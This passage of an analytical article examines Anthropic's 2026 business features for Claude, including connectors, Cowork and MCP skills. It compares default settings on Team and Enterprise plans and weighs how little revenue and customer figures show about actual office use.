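Anthropic says the additions let Claude work with a server "more like it works with another agent". This again raises the unsolved question of which permissions one agent should pass to another. If Carta's server is running an agent, the user may have authorised Claude without knowing which agent does the next part of the work.

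The company chose quite different defaults for the autumn's features. This table combines its help pages with its release notes for November.

| Feature | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' full applications | On with the connector | On with the connector |
| Claude Sheets and Whiteboards (beta) | On | Off |
| Claude Data | Available | On from 20 November, unless an Owner had already saved a setting |
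| Skills over MCP (beta) | Off until an administrator enables it | Coming soon |
| File transfers with connected apps (beta) | Off | Off |
| New version of projects, for streams of related work (beta) | Turns on from 9 December for eligible organisations, unless an Owner opts out | Off |

On Enterprise plans, then, an Owner has to enable blank Claude spreadsheets but not an embedded application that lets Claude edit the company's live project plan. Anthropic may reason that the Owner already approved the partner by adding the connector. The opposite defaults would make more sense if they were based on possible harm, because mistakes in a new spreadsheet are less likely to reach colleagues immediately.

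### Did the business push work?

Anthropic sold far more to businesses in 2026, but there is much less evidence that large numbers of office workers started using Cowork and connectors. Nolan's article on the company's October securities filing put revenue at $16.3 billion. Given the filing date, that figure can only cover part of 2026, but it is already about three and a half times the $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

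Revenue is a good sign that customers use Claude, because many pay according to how much they use, but it doesn't show what they use Claude for. The total includes Claude Code and the models that other companies build into their own products, so it could have grown this much even if few accountants had used Cowork.

| Figure | What it measures | What it shows about Cowork and connectors |
|---|---|---|
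| $16.3 billion in revenue, October 2026 filing | Sales of everything Anthropic offers | Very little on its own |
| More than 300,000 business customers, September 2025 | Customers before the push began | A starting point for comparison |
| Almost half of sampled tool calls were for software engineering, February 2026 | Use through Anthropic's API | Actual use of agents, but not of Cowork |
| About 500,000 users exposed to a Cowork flaw, July 2026 | People the flaw could have affected | A rough hint of Cowork's reach, from an AI-written summary |
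| More than 950 servers in the connectors directory, July 2026 | What users could connect | Availability |
| More than 9,000 connectors and plugins, November 2026 | What users could connect or install | Availability |

The last two figures count different things, so they don't establish a ninefold rise in four months. The November total adds plugins and includes listings made by the community. Even a true ninefold rise would show only that developers expected people to want connectors, not that many people used them.

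Anthropic's defaults also make some other measures unreliable. A count of organisations with Cowork or partners' full applications enabled would include many where nobody had tried them.

Independent evidence also points more to programming. The survey in which organisations reported skipping software purchases was about building replacements with coding agents, not about staff using Claude to update Asana.

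Individual customers do describe using Claude for office work. Paul Simpson, finance and technology chief at LifeMoves, a Californian charity for homeless people, told Anthropic that Claude had worked through county, state and federal budgets and mapped how the funding connected. He estimated that the report would have taken his team weeks, and he planned to use it for the charity's strategy and budget. At the used-car seller Carvana, employees start tasks at a desk and pick them up on their phones. These accounts are evidence of real use, but Anthropic chose them for a product announcement, which wouldn't include customers who had given up on Cowork.

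A less direct sign is a billing feature that Anthropic added on 6 November. Eligible Enterprise customers can tag projects with a charge code or a client's matter number and track most of their spending on each. Law firms and consultancies use such codes to bill clients, so at least some of Anthropic's customers probably wanted to account for Claude's work the same way.

The most useful figures would be how many employees have Claude change something in a connected service each week, and how many still do six months later. How often they undo those changes would show whether the work was any good.
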